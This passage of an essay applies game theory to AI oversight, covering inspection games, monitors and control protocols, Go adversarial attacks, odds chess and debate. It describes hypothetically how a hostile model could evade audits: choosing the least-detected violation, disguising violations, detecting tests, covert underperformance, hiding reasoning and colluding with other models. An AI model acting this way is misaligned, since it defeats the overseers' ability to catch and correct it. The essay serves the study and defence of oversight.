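# Measuring how well AI models plan against an opponent, and when oversight fails because of it

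## What planning against an opponent is

Adversarial planning means choosing a course of action when an opponent is trying to make it fail and adapts to what the planner does. Most planning involves no such opponent. When a company moves its customer records to a new database, for example, its engineers list the programs that read the old one, copy the data, run both systems side by side for a few weeks and switch over on a quiet weekend. A forgotten script may break, or the copying may take twice as long as planned, but nobody is hiding these problems from the engineers or changing tactics when they start looking.

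Now suppose that a capable intruder has access to the company's network, reads the engineers' messages and wants to keep that access through the move. The technical steps stay the same, but each one now also gives the intruder information. If the engineers close the stolen accounts first, the intruder learns of the discovery and opens new ones. Real defenders face this problem. In August 2025, the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, and its partners published advice on Chinese state-sponsored groups that hold long-term access to telecommunications networks (CISA, 2025). According to a summary by the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, which co-wrote the advice, defenders should fully understand the intruders' accesses before taking any visible countermeasure, to have the best chance of removing the intruders completely. An earlier joint advisory (CISA, 2020) lists repairing the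 affected systems too early as a common mistake, since the adversary may notice and change tactics.

Several methods of overseeing AI models could put people in the position of those engineers. In these methods, a model does some work, and people or other models check it. If the model were working against the checks, its overseers would be planning against an opponent, and the outcome would depend partly on which side planned better.

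### Long tasks, general ability and motive

A contested migration differs from an uncontested one in more than length. The best-known measure of how long a task AI models can handle is the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in working time for a human expert, that an AI agent should complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. The tasks are self-contained, well specified and mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models complete tasks of about a working week and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that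 these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) notes that none of the tasks behind its original measurements required competing with people or other agents. The paper also rates its longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messier than a benchmark. One is an environment that changes even if the agent does nothing, which covers the unreliable script. Another is competition against agents or programs that "actively exploit weakness or suboptimal behavior", which covers the intruder. A rising time horizon is therefore good evidence of progress on the ordinary migration. That progress may carry over to the contested migration, where keeping a long plan in order also helps, but these tasks could not show whether it does.

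*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) varied both the length of a task and the strength of the competitor in it. Models ran a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. A competitor raised what customers expected, partly on a fixed schedule and partly in response to the model. Whenever the company had improved its product, the competitor matched a random 20% to 50% of the improvement. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 in charge, weakening the competitor generally made the task easier, and removing it made the task much easier. But cutting the simulation to 50 days still left every model tested with less money than it started with.

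This fits the view that competing against a rival is difficult in its own right, but the support is modest. The competitor is a formula that reacts without planning or bluffing, and the test of its strength used only one model. A 50-day run also differs from a 500-day run in more than difficulty, because a company with no customers has little time in 50 days to earn back what it spends.

General intelligence is also different from planning against an opponent. Being good at many kinds of problems probably helps against an opponent, but METR describes AI abilities as uneven, or "jagged", relative to those of humans, so we can't tell from a high score in coding or mathematics how well a model handles an opponent.

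The ability to plan against an opponent is also separate from the motive to use it against one's overseers. A poker program can plan very well against its opponents without any inclination to oppose the people who run it. A red team, meaning people or models who attack a system to find its weaknesses before a real adversary does, uses adversarial planning to help the system's owner. A model might also be inclined to resist its overseers but plan so badly that they catch it at once. A test of adversarial planning therefore doesn't show whether a model would use the skill against its overseers. The test is still worth running, because a model that could outplan its overseers might also be able to hide an inclination to resist them.

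### The overseer and the planning gap

Here, "the overseer" means the people, models and procedures that check a model's work and can stop or correct it. It can include an engineer who reads the code a model writes, a second model that screens that code, and a rule that two people must approve every release.

The planning gap is the difference in adversarial planning ability between a model and its overseer on a given task. It is defined per task because a model could be much better than its overseer at spotting weak points in unfamiliar code but much worse at predicting what a suspicious auditor will do next.

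The outcome also depends on structural advantages, meaning anything other than skill that favours one side, such as more information, more attempts or the right to move last. Reading the engineers' messages gives the intruder one such advantage. The engineers have others, because they can disconnect the network and make their plans on paper in a room the intruder cannot hear.

The oversight threshold is the planning gap beyond which an oversight technique fails more often than is acceptable. It need not fall where the model and overseer plan equally well. An overseer with large structural advantages may cope with a model that plans better than it does, but without them it may need to plan clearly better than the model. The threshold also depends on the failure rate people will accept, which is presumably higher for a draft web page than for a power station's software.

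### Matching pennies

A very small game can introduce game theory's exact terms for most of this. In matching pennies, two players called Even and Odd each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails, then show their coins at the same time. If the coins match, Even wins a point from Odd. If they differ, Odd wins a point from Even. These are Even's results; Odd's are the same with the sign reversed.

| | Odd shows heads | Odd shows tails |
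|---|---|---|
| Even shows heads | +1 | −1 |
| Even shows tails | −1 | +1 |

It is also nearly the simplest inspection possible. Odd hides something in one of two places, and Even has time to search only one.

Suppose Odd shows heads 70% of the time. If Even always shows heads, Even wins 70% of the rounds and loses 30%, for an average gain of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points per round. Always showing tails would lose an average of 0.4 points, and any mixture of the two falls in between. Always showing heads is therefore Even's best response, which means the strategy that does best against the opponent's given strategy.

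But Odd can adapt. Against an Even who always shows heads, Odd's best response is always to show tails, which wins every round. Even then does better with tails, Odd with heads, and the chase goes on. To see where it can stop, let Even show heads with probability *a* and Odd with probability *b*. Even's average result per round is then

(2*a* − 1)(2*b* − 1).

If Odd shows heads half the time, the second bracket is zero and Even averages zero whatever Even does. The same holds for Odd if Even shows heads half the time. When both do this, neither can gain by changing only their own strategy, which is what makes a set of strategies an equilibrium. This game has no other equilibrium. If a player shows one side more than half the time, the opponent does best by always choosing the side that wins against it, and the first player then gains by switching sides.

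Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines a strategy's exploitability as the value of the game at equilibrium minus what the strategy earns against an opponent who plays the best response to it. Matching pennies has an equilibrium value of zero, and Odd's 70% habit earns −0.4 a round against Even's best response, so its exploitability is 0 − (−0.4) = 0.4 points a round. An even mixture has an exploitability of zero. Always showing heads, which was Even's winning reply to Odd's habit, has an exploitability of 1, the highest possible in this game. *StratFormer* (2026), a paper on games such as poker, warns that a best response can become highly exploitable if the player has misjudged the opponent. An overseer who designs every check around the last attack runs the same risk.

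Poker adds hidden information: facts about the state of play that one side knows and the other must infer, such as the cards in a player's hand. In matching pennies, the only such fact is the other player's coin. Suppose Odd plays perfectly, choosing heads or tails at random with equal probability, but Even sees Odd's coin before choosing in one round out of five. Even wins all of those rounds and half of the others, or 60% overall. Even's lead comes from a structural advantage, not from any mistake in Odd's choices, and Odd can remove it only by covering the coin.

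### Elo ratings and exploitability

Exploitability can be hard to work out, so people who compare players usually count wins. The Elo rating, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for chess, turns wins and losses into a score for each player. The difference between two scores predicts how often each will win:

p = 1/(1 + 10^((E_opponent − E_self)/400))

Here E is a player's rating and p is the player's expected share of the points, with a draw counting as half a win. When two players have equal ratings, each is expected to score 50%. A player rated 200 points below the opponent is expected to score 24%, and a player rated 400 points below is expected to score 9%. The formula uses only the difference between the ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would not change any prediction.

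Elo measures a player's standing relative to the others in the pool, whereas exploitability measures distance from perfect play. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) calls exploitability the standard metric for how closely a set of strategies approximates an equilibrium.

A player's Elo rating and exploitability can disagree badly. In matching pennies, a player who chooses heads or tails at random with equal probability scores 50% against both experts and beginners, and so ranks near the middle even though nobody can exploit them. A player who is good at spotting other people's habits will rank higher but may still lose heavily to someone who spots theirs. Elo also cannot separate skill from structural advantage. If Even wins 60% of rounds because of the glimpsed coins, the formula implies a lead of about 70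 points, none of which reflects better play.

The Go program KataGo is the opposite case, with a very high rating but also high exploitability. It plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat it, using less than 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo. This attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, a cycle that a single list of ratings cannot represent.

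The attackers did have advantages. They could query KataGo's network on any position, KataGo stayed fixed throughout, and they could play as many training games as their budget allowed. A model facing a monitor that never changes might have some of the same advantages if it could practice against a copy of the monitor.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) rates one version of KataGo, trained to withstand adversarial attacks, at about 3,951 points. The highest human rating on record at the time was 3,877. By the rating formula, that version should win about 60% of its games against the best human ever rated, but the rating doesn't measure how it would do against an opponent built specifically to beat it.

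For oversight, exploitability is closer to what matters, because a model working against its overseer would look for that overseer's particular weaknesses. Ding points out that much research on game-playing AI measures success against fixed programs, average players or a few games with experts, and that it is unclear how well the resulting strategies would do against an opponent who studies them. But exploitability can be calculated exactly only for small games. In Go, which has around 10^172 possible positions, Wang and colleagues explain that a successful attacker gives only a lower bound on exploitability. The strategy may be much more exploitable than that attacker shows, and if an attacker fails, a different one might still succeed.

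### Strategy without a known board

In matching pennies and Go, both sides know the rules, the available moves and what the opponent wants. In a real contest over oversight, neither side could count on knowing all of this. A researcher in AI control, the study of safety measures that should hold even if a model works against them, has proposed calling the ability to plan under such conditions "flexible adversarial strategy under uncertainty".

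The proposal describes what a model that secretly opposes its overseers would have to judge. The model would need to estimate whether an action will be caught, whether being caught would prove bad intent, and how bad the consequences would be. It would also have to judge whether its information is reliable, since the situation might be a test and the overseers might have shaped what it believes about their methods. And it would have to work out what others want, including whether other models share its aims and would trust it enough to cooperate.

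The author says these judgements are hard because the opponent's knowledge, powers and psychology are all uncertain, and because nobody can list every possible situation and action and then calculate an answer. The author therefore avoids the word "strategy", which readers too easily take to mean well-defined domains like chess, where a player has trouble searching through the moves but knows which moves exist. The author also rejected "Machiavellian intelligence" because it leaves out the stranger kinds of uncertainty, such as doubt about whether one's own evidence is genuine.

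An overseer has to make similar judgements about its opponent. In the contested migration, the engineers do not know how many ways in the intruder has, whether the logs are genuine, or whether a contractor is involved. So the planning gap depends on how well both sides handle such uncertainty, not only on how clever the model is.

The author expects the ability to lag behind coding, and a small experiment with the hidden-role game One Night Ultimate Werewolf reinforced that impression. If it does lag, that could matter a good deal for deciding which models count as trusted, meaning that people judge them not capable enough to cause a catastrophe by working against their overseers. The list of skills is still an informal proposal, based on thinking through the model's situation rather than on test data, and the skills may turn out to be several abilities that improve at different speeds.

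Anyone who relies on oversight needs to know which techniques require the overseer to be the better planner, and how to tell when the overseer no longer is. Test scores alone may not show this in time, because they depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance. Kwa and colleagues found that elicitation can make a very large difference, and they treat their own results as a lower bound. If testers put too little effort into elicitation, a model could pass the oversight threshold while its measured score was still well below it.

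## Monitoring and control protocols

The most direct way to oversee a model is to watch its work and check whatever looks wrong. A monitor receives a record of the model's activity, such as the code it wrote, the commands it ran or its written reasoning, and gives each item a suspicion score. The most suspicious items go to an audit, a slower and more expensive check by a person or another model. If the audit finds a violation, the overseer blocks or reverses the action, takes away the model's access or retrains the model.

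*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports that monitoring is nearly universal among frontier systems, though some developers monitor much more thoroughly than others. It warns that adversarial attacks can defeat monitors, and that a monitor may become less reliable if developers also use its scores to train the model.

A control protocol is a set of rules for using a model that may be hostile. It limits what the model can access, requires review of certain outputs before they take effect, and provides a fallback for when something looks wrong. In the database migration, a protocol might let the model write the copying scripts but withhold the passwords to the customer records. A trusted model would read every script and pass the most suspicious ones to an engineer. If the engineer was not satisfied with a script, the company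 would discard it and use a plainer one written by the trusted model.

Assuming that a model may be hostile can seem insulting when it has done nothing wrong. Similarly, in arms control, officials often criticized analysts for assuming that a state might cheat on a treaty it had ratified, as Avenhaus (2004) reports in *Applications of Inspection Games*. The reply was that nobody can show that inspections make compliance a state's best choice without working out what would happen if it cheated.

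Many of these arrangements have a weaker planner oversee a stronger one. Casper and Mindermann describe research in which people and weaker, relatively trusted models together monitor a stronger model that nobody fully trusts. They add that the alignment of the overseeing models is also unverified.

### The inspection game

Game theorists have studied this situation since the early 1960s, when the US arms control agency commissioned work on treaty inspections. In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources checks on someone who might gain by breaking the rules. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) stress in *Inspection games* that the inspected party can manipulate the data to conceal a violation, so the inspector can't treat the data like ordinary measurements.

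Suppose a violation gains the model *g* if the overseer misses it and costs the model *L* if the overseer catches it, while honest work counts as zero. The overseer audits a random share *q* of actions, and an audit detects a violation with probability *d*. The overseer therefore catches a violation with probability *qd*, and the model can expect it to bring

(1 − *qd*)*g* − *qdL*.

Violating doesn't pay if this is zero or less, which means

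*qd* ≥ *g*/(*g* + *L*).

Avenhaus derives the same condition for a state under an arms treaty. If a violation gains 1 when missed and costs 9 when caught, the right-hand side is 1/10, and the overseer needs to audit the following shares:

| Chance that an audit detects a violation | Share of actions to audit |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 100% |
| Below 0.1 | No share is enough |

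The overseer can make up for weak audits by auditing more often, as long as the detection rate is at least 0.1. Below that rate, violators still come out ahead even if the overseer audits everything.

A heavier penalty would reduce the detection chance needed. If the model lost 99 instead of 9 when caught, a combined detection chance of 1% would be enough. But *L* is the loss as the model values it, and it is hard to know how much retraining or shutdown would matter to a model, if at all.

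Ticket inspection on Munich's public transport is a simple case. A passenger who rides without a ticket saves the fare if nobody checks and pays a fine if somebody does. Fare dodging therefore stops paying once inspectors check a share of passengers equal to the fare divided by the fine. Avenhaus found that Munich's figures roughly met this condition. In theory the fines should then have covered the cost of the inspectors, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that they covered only about half. One reason, according to Avenhaus, was that habitual fare dodgers often recognized the inspectors before being checked.

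### How planning skill lowers the detection rate

The Munich fare dodgers lowered their chance of meeting an inspector while riding without a ticket, but did not change how many passengers the inspectors checked. In the formula, this is a fall in *d*, the detection rate. A model's planning ability also affects *d*, because the detection rate depends on who chooses the violation as well as on the audit.

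Suppose there are ten kinds of violation, all equally profitable. Audits detect nine of them 90% of the time and the tenth only 5% of the time. The average detection rate is 81.5%, so with the same gain and penalty as before, auditing about 12% of actions looks sufficient. A model that picks at random would do badly at that audit rate, but a model that knows the audits well always picks the tenth kind, and no audit rate deters it. An overseer who estimates *d* from a red team's attempts will also overestimate it if the red team plans less well than the model. Researchers have begun to study how quickly *d* falls as the planning gap widens by fitting skill curves for overseers and adversaries.

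Repeating an audit helps less than it seems to. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which an auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls each year and detects a deficiency in an inspected control 80% of the time. The chance of finding a given deficiency is 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% in one year and 1 − 0.68³, or about 69%, over three. This calculation applies to a problem that persists, like a secret account on the network. Data that an intruder copied in one night may leave nothing for next year's auditor to find. The calculation also assumes that the audits are independent. If the intruder put the account somewhere this kind of audit doesn't cover, every audit will miss it.

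The same example supports raising the detection rate, which automated checks can do with few resources, or aiming the inspections better. Avenhaus notes that in arms control, inspectors should put most effort where violators gain most from cheating, and that cheating will concentrate there too. Overseers can also aim audits with a suspicion score, but the score depends on behavior the model controls, so a good planner may be able to make a violation look more routine than honest work. Overseers can limit this by choosing some audits at random, since planning can't change the outcome of a fair draw.

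They also have to keep doing the audits. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, analyze a game in which the auditor, too, responds to incentives. The auditor earns a reward for catching a bad answer but pays for each audit and for false alarms. If the model always behaves well, auditing is a waste, so the auditor stops; then misbehaving pays, and the auditor has a reason to start again. In the simplest version, where audits are always right, the equilibrium audit rate is

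*p* = (extra gain from misbehaving)/(reward for good behavior − payoff when caught).

At equilibrium, how often the model misbehaves depends only on the auditor's rewards and costs. Doubling the gap between the model's reward and its punishment halves the rate of auditing but doesn't change how often the model misbehaves.

Agarwal and colleagues adjusted the rewards throughout training, which cut hallucinations by up to 52% in their programming experiments with a small language model. Training had encouraged these mistakes, and the experiments did not involve a model plotting against its auditor.

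A simpler remedy is for the overseer to commit to an audit rate in advance. Avenhaus shows that when inspections sometimes raise false alarms, an inspector who credibly announces a strategy can keep the other side fully honest, while one who is free to skip inspections cannot. For the company, that would mean setting a rule that engineers read a tenth of all scripts, and following it even after a year without finding anything.

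### When deterrence fails

All of this assumes that the penalty can deter the model. A model that expects its developer to replace it next week may have nothing to lose, and another may value its goal so highly that no available penalty outweighs it.

Auditing half of all actions with a detection rate of 0.2 just satisfies the deterrence condition in the table. But it catches only 10% of violations, so a model that attempts a violation anyway succeeds nine times out of ten. To stop 99% of attempts, the overseer would have to audit everything and detect 99% of violations before they caused harm. A protocol that relies on deterrence can therefore work with much weaker audits than one that has to block every attempt.

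The formula also assumes that catching a violation proves it was deliberate. But some violations look like honest failure. A model might covertly underperform on work it doesn't want to succeed, for example, and an audit could find the bad work without finding grounds for punishment.

Finally, the game has only one potential violator. If the auditor is also an AI model, the two might collude. Agarwal and colleagues compare this to supervisors who collude with the organizations they oversee, and cite an old proposal to reward law enforcers well enough that colluding would be irrational. It is unclear what the equivalent reward would be for a model whose aims nobody has verified. Several models could also share a plan in which each one's part looks harmless. The detection rate for single actions would then be a poor guide to the chance of detecting the plan.

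### When being outplanned does not matter

The mathematician John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem in 1928. It applies to every two-player game with a finite number of strategies in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In such a game, each player has a strategy, often a random mixture, that guarantees a certain average result against any opponent, however well that opponent plans.

Suppose a hostile model can hide a flaw in a company's payment code, where it would do 3 units of damage if missed, or in its reporting code, where it would do 1. The overseer has time to check only one of them, and a check always finds a flaw if there is one. If the overseer checks the payment code with probability *x*, a flaw there does 3(1 − *x*) units of damage on average. A flaw in the reporting code does *x* units on average, because the overseer misses it when checking the payment code. The two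 averages are equal at *x* = 3/4, where both are 0.75.

If the overseer checks the payment code at random three times out of four, the average loss is at most 0.75 whatever the model does. This limit holds even if the model is far more intelligent than the overseer and knows the three-in-four rule, provided it can't predict the individual draws. It also holds if the model has a goal other than causing the greatest possible loss.

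An average loss of 0.75 could still be unacceptable. No other way of choosing between the two checks would lower it, so the overseer would need a larger structural advantage, such as enough time to run both.

The guarantee also covers only the game that the overseer has solved. If the model can also hide a flaw in the installation scripts, causing a loss of 2, and the overseer did not consider that move, the model makes it every time. The average loss is then 2, even though the overseer made no error in its calculations.

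Other games are too large to solve exactly, so the overseer must use an approximation, which a good opponent may exploit. Approximations can work even in very large games. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, researchers found a way to approximate an equilibrium that worked for Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and a game tree 10^175 times larger than Go's. But the rules of Stratego define every legal move, and nobody has a list of everything a model could do on a company's network. A model that plans better than the overseer is dangerous there because much of good planning is finding moves the other side overlooked.

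### Reading the model's reasoning

An overseer who could see the model's plans would need much less skill to counter them. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor that reads it has an advantage like the one Even gets from glimpsing Odd's coin.

This advantage depends on the assumption that a model must work out hard plans in text. The argument for this is that a language model does a limited amount of computation for each piece of text it produces. To carry out a longer chain of dependent steps, it can write down intermediate results and read them back, as a person does with long division. Planning against a capable overseer seems to need many such steps, because the model has to consider what the overseer will check, how it will react to what it finds, and how to respond. A model that could do this only by writing out the steps would leave a record of the plan.

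Casper and Mindermann point out that written reasoning doesn't always show how a model reached its decision. In some experiments, models took an answer from a hint but presented a logical argument for it. This is a fair reason not to treat the text as a full account, but using a hint is easy, and a model can presumably do it without writing anything down. The experiments don't show whether models can also omit the steps of a plan that is hard for them.

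Training that directly shapes the written reasoning is a more serious problem. Casper and Mindermann warn that a model penalized for writing down bad intentions may learn to obscure them, sometimes in actively misleading ways. The assumption that a model's plans appear in its written reasoning will also weaken as models become able to do more without writing. One way to check would be to compare how well a model plays against opponents when it can write out its reasoning and when it can't. If it played almost as well without writing, overseers would have less reason to expect its plans to appear in the text.

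### Chess with a missing piece

Chess offers unusually clear measurements of how large a planning gap a structural advantage can offset, because the stronger side can start without one of its pieces. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program far stronger than any human, has versions built for these "odds" games.

Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess, lost a match 14–2 to the chess engine Leela when it started without a knight. This was a good result, as players from the world's top 50 had previously scored 4% in 80 games against the same version, without a win, according to Chessdom's *Hikaru Nakamura vs Leela*. When Leela started without a rook, Nakamura lost by 9.5 to 4.5, according to Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025), and was surprised that the larger handicap had not helped more. He drew a very fast match in which Leela had no queen.

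Those games gave each player about three minutes plus two seconds a move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports on a November 2025 tournament that gave the humans 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela played at its usual fast pace. In 31 games at rook odds against club players and masters, Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. The project estimates that, at this pace, an opponent would need a rating of about 2,400 (international master) to match Leela at rook odds and about 2,600 (strong grandmaster) at knight odds.

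| Leela starts without | Time per player | Opponents | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | 3 min + 2 s a move | Nakamura | 14 out of 16 |
| A rook | 3 min + 2 s a move | Nakamura | 9.5 out of 14 |
| A rook | Mostly 3 min + 2 s a move | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 44.5 out of 59 |
| A rook | 90 min + 30 s a move | Players rated 1,900 to 2,463 | 22 out of 31 |

After adjusting for the strength of the opponents, Leela Chess Zero estimates that the extra time in the slow rook games was worth about 600 rating points compared with the fast ones. Under the Elo formula, gaining 600 points on an equal opponent raises a player's expected score from 50% to 97%. If anything similar applies to oversight, a reviewer with an afternoon to read a script could cope with a much larger planning gap than one who must approve it in seconds.

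With a big enough handicap, humans can beat a superhuman planner. In 2026 the Leela Chess Zero project offered a prize to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 fast games in which Leela gave up its queen and the human gave up only a knight. The project's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong won 20 to 14. Much weaker players can keep up when Leela gives up its queen and they give up nothing. A chess forum thread, *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, estimates that players need a rating of roughly 2,350 to break even with five minutes each, but must be near Nakamura's level with one minute each and no added time.

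A starting advantage was not enough to win. In Jerusalem, every human who started with an extra rook and won played with at least 97% accuracy, as measured by a chess engine, while some who played with 90% to 92% accuracy lost. Leela kept the position complicated until its opponent made a mistake, and each mistake reduced the human's advantage. Overseers who start with better information or control of the network could similarly lose their lead through a series of small mistakes.

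Training for the handicap also matters. Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the odds versions, reports that they do far better than ordinary chess engines at the same odds in tests against programs that imitate human play. One difference is that they avoid even exchanges of pieces. So strength in normal chess doesn't fully predict strength when starting at a disadvantage, and a model's general planning ability might likewise understate how well it could plan under tight restrictions if it had trained under them.

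The comparison with chess has limits. Both chess players see the whole board, and a rook removed at the start stays off it, whereas an overseer may be wrong about which advantages it still has. But an overseer can do things that no chess player can, such as stopping the game or removing the opponent's pieces halfway through. It may not need to win, either. Players in the queen-for-knight challenge found draws fairly easy to get, because Leela allowed repeated positions when it was far behind. An overseer can often get something like a draw by refusing any action it doesn't understand, although each refusal loses some of the model's usefulness. Chess results therefore can't show that an overseer with a particular advantage is safe, but they give reason to doubt anyone who is sure of it without testing that overseer against an opponent.

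### Weak programs that beat strong ones

In odds chess, the weaker planner starts with extra material. The weak Go program that beat KataGo instead had extra knowledge of its opponent, and it won by leading KataGo into blunders that a person would avoid. Wang and colleagues found that human experts could learn the method and use it without a computer's help, and that it worked against other superhuman Go programs without retraining.

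*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* tested three defenses. In the first, which KataGo's developer had already tried, a small share of KataGo's training games started from positions like those in the attack. This stopped the original attacker, but after more training, a new version of the attacker won 56% of its games against a May 2024 version of KataGo. KataGo was searching 65,536 positions per move, about a thousand times what it needs for superhuman play.

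For the second defense, the researchers spent nine rounds alternately training an attacker to beat the current defender and training the defender to beat that attacker. The last defender played well against every earlier attacker, but the ninth attacker still won 42% of games against it at the same very deep level of search. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender, won 81% of games at a moderate level of search but only 4% when the defender searched eight times as much. The third defense replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, and the resulting program lost 78% of its games to an attacker adapted to it.

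The defenses worked against attacks the program had already encountered and often made new attacks harder to develop, but none withstood an attacker trained specifically against the finished defense. According to the paper, Go should be a favorable case for defense, since the moves are limited and the defending program is far better than any human.

The Go attacks suggest that a fixed AI monitor can do very well on average and still have a blind spot that a much weaker opponent could use. However, a deployed model might not get as much practice as the Go attackers did, because its overseers could catch an early attempt and change the monitor. The Go paper suggests a similar defense, in which the defender keeps updating while its opponent is learning.

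The result can also favor the overseer, who may be the weaker planner but have extra knowledge. Developers can hold a model fixed, run copies of it as often as they like and see how it responds to thousands of situations, roughly as KataGo's attackers could. They might find reliable weaknesses in a model that would outplan them in a fair contest. But KataGo could not tell a practice game from a real one. Casper and Mindermann report that AI models can now often detect when someone is testing them, and a hostile model that noticed a test could behave differently than it would when the result counted.

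## Debate between models

A monitor has to find whatever is wrong with a model's work. In debate, a second model does the searching, and the overseer only has to judge what that model points out. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the method for training models on tasks that are too complicated for people to judge directly. It works as follows:

1. Two models see the same question.
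2. Each gives an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements for their own answer or against the other's.
4. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense, so both models learn to win more often.

Suppose the question is where the judge should go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it is warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may not have thought of either point but can weigh both.

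The proposal rests on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, models trained to win will tend to become honest. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as something to test for each kind of judge and task.

### What a limited judge can settle

In a theoretical analysis, the same paper replaces the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, whose number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. If both debaters play optimally, this judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the calculation takes exponentially long. One example is whether a player can force a win in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

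For example, suppose Alice says that there are seven primes below 16. There are six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Alice has to split her count between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks the half where the count is wrong. They repeat this until one number is left.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Alice's split | True counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 4 and 2 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 1 and 1 |
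| 12–15 | 2 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 1 and 0 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 for 14, 1 for 15 | 0 and 0 |

Alice now has to defend the claim that 15 is prime, and the judge can see that it is 3 × 5. The judge has checked four additions and one number. If the range covered all numbers with up to 100 binary digits, the debate would need 100 rounds, while counting the primes one by one would require testing about 10^30 numbers. If Alice had said six at the start, all her later claims could have been true, and Bob would have had nothing to attack.

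The judge needs to read only a small part of a debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove that for any question a circuit of *s* logic gates can answer, the judge needs to inspect at most log(*s*) + 3 bits of the exchange. For a million gates, that is about 23 bits.

### What debate requires instead

The judge in the prime example could be a far worse planner than either debater. Debate depends on how well the two debaters plan compared with each other, rather than how well the model plans compared with its overseer, and on some additional conditions.

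The honest debater must be able to answer the dishonest one. If Bob could not count primes and picked the range 0–7, Alice would defend a correct count and win. Using two copies of one model as debaters keeps the planning gap between them close to zero, but equal skill isn't enough if the false side is easier to argue. Some evidence suggests the false side is usually harder to argue. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, although in direct comparisons their arguments against their own beliefs were rated higher for quality. It also found that when debaters speak in turn, the judge tends to favor the second speaker, an advantage unrelated to the truth.

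Debate also requires that the debaters not collude against the judge. Since one side's gain is the other's loss, colluding can't earn them both more reward. This protects the judge only if the models are motivated by reward. Two copies of a model with a shared aim outside the game could agree to let a falsehood pass. Removing the second debater avoids this risk, and *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops protocols in which a single model proves its answer to the judge.

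Finally, the judge must decide the last step correctly. As with audits, high average accuracy isn't enough, because a skilled debater can steer the debate toward the questions that the judge gets wrong.

### Flaws that neither side can find

The PSPACE result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes the obfuscated-arguments problem, which can arise without it. In their experiments, people debated physics questions in front of human judges, and a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

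They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two unknown primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number isn't prime, but they don't know its factors. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime, arguing that it has no factor below some number *X* and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false, but has to guess which. If Bob could reliably tell, and keep doing so as Alice split the range further, Bob could factor the number, which neither debater can do. After about a thousand rounds, the debate almost certainly ends on a number that isn't a factor, so Alice wins.

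Here the debaters are equally capable and both know that Alice is wrong, but the false claim still wins. The judge can't just side with the debater who says there must be a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to fool anyone, since a judge could learn that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than finding its factors. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. The honest ones were also long, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to favor the honest side.

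The inspection game helps show which arguments a judge can safely trust. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false. With the same gain and penalty as in the audit table, deterring the lie takes a 10% chance of detection, so the judge would have to check 100 random steps. But if the conclusion could be wrong only when at least 100 steps were false, checking one random step would be enough. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws, either because the argument is short or because it fails only if it has many flaws.

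### Protocols for debaters with limited computing power

One reply is the simplest protocol in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), in which Alice writes out the whole argument, Bob points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. Alice's claim about RSA-2048 would then require more than 10^300 divisions, so Alice could never finish writing it out. In this protocol, the honest debater needs only a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, so a weaker planner can beat a much stronger one.

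That guarantee has several conditions:

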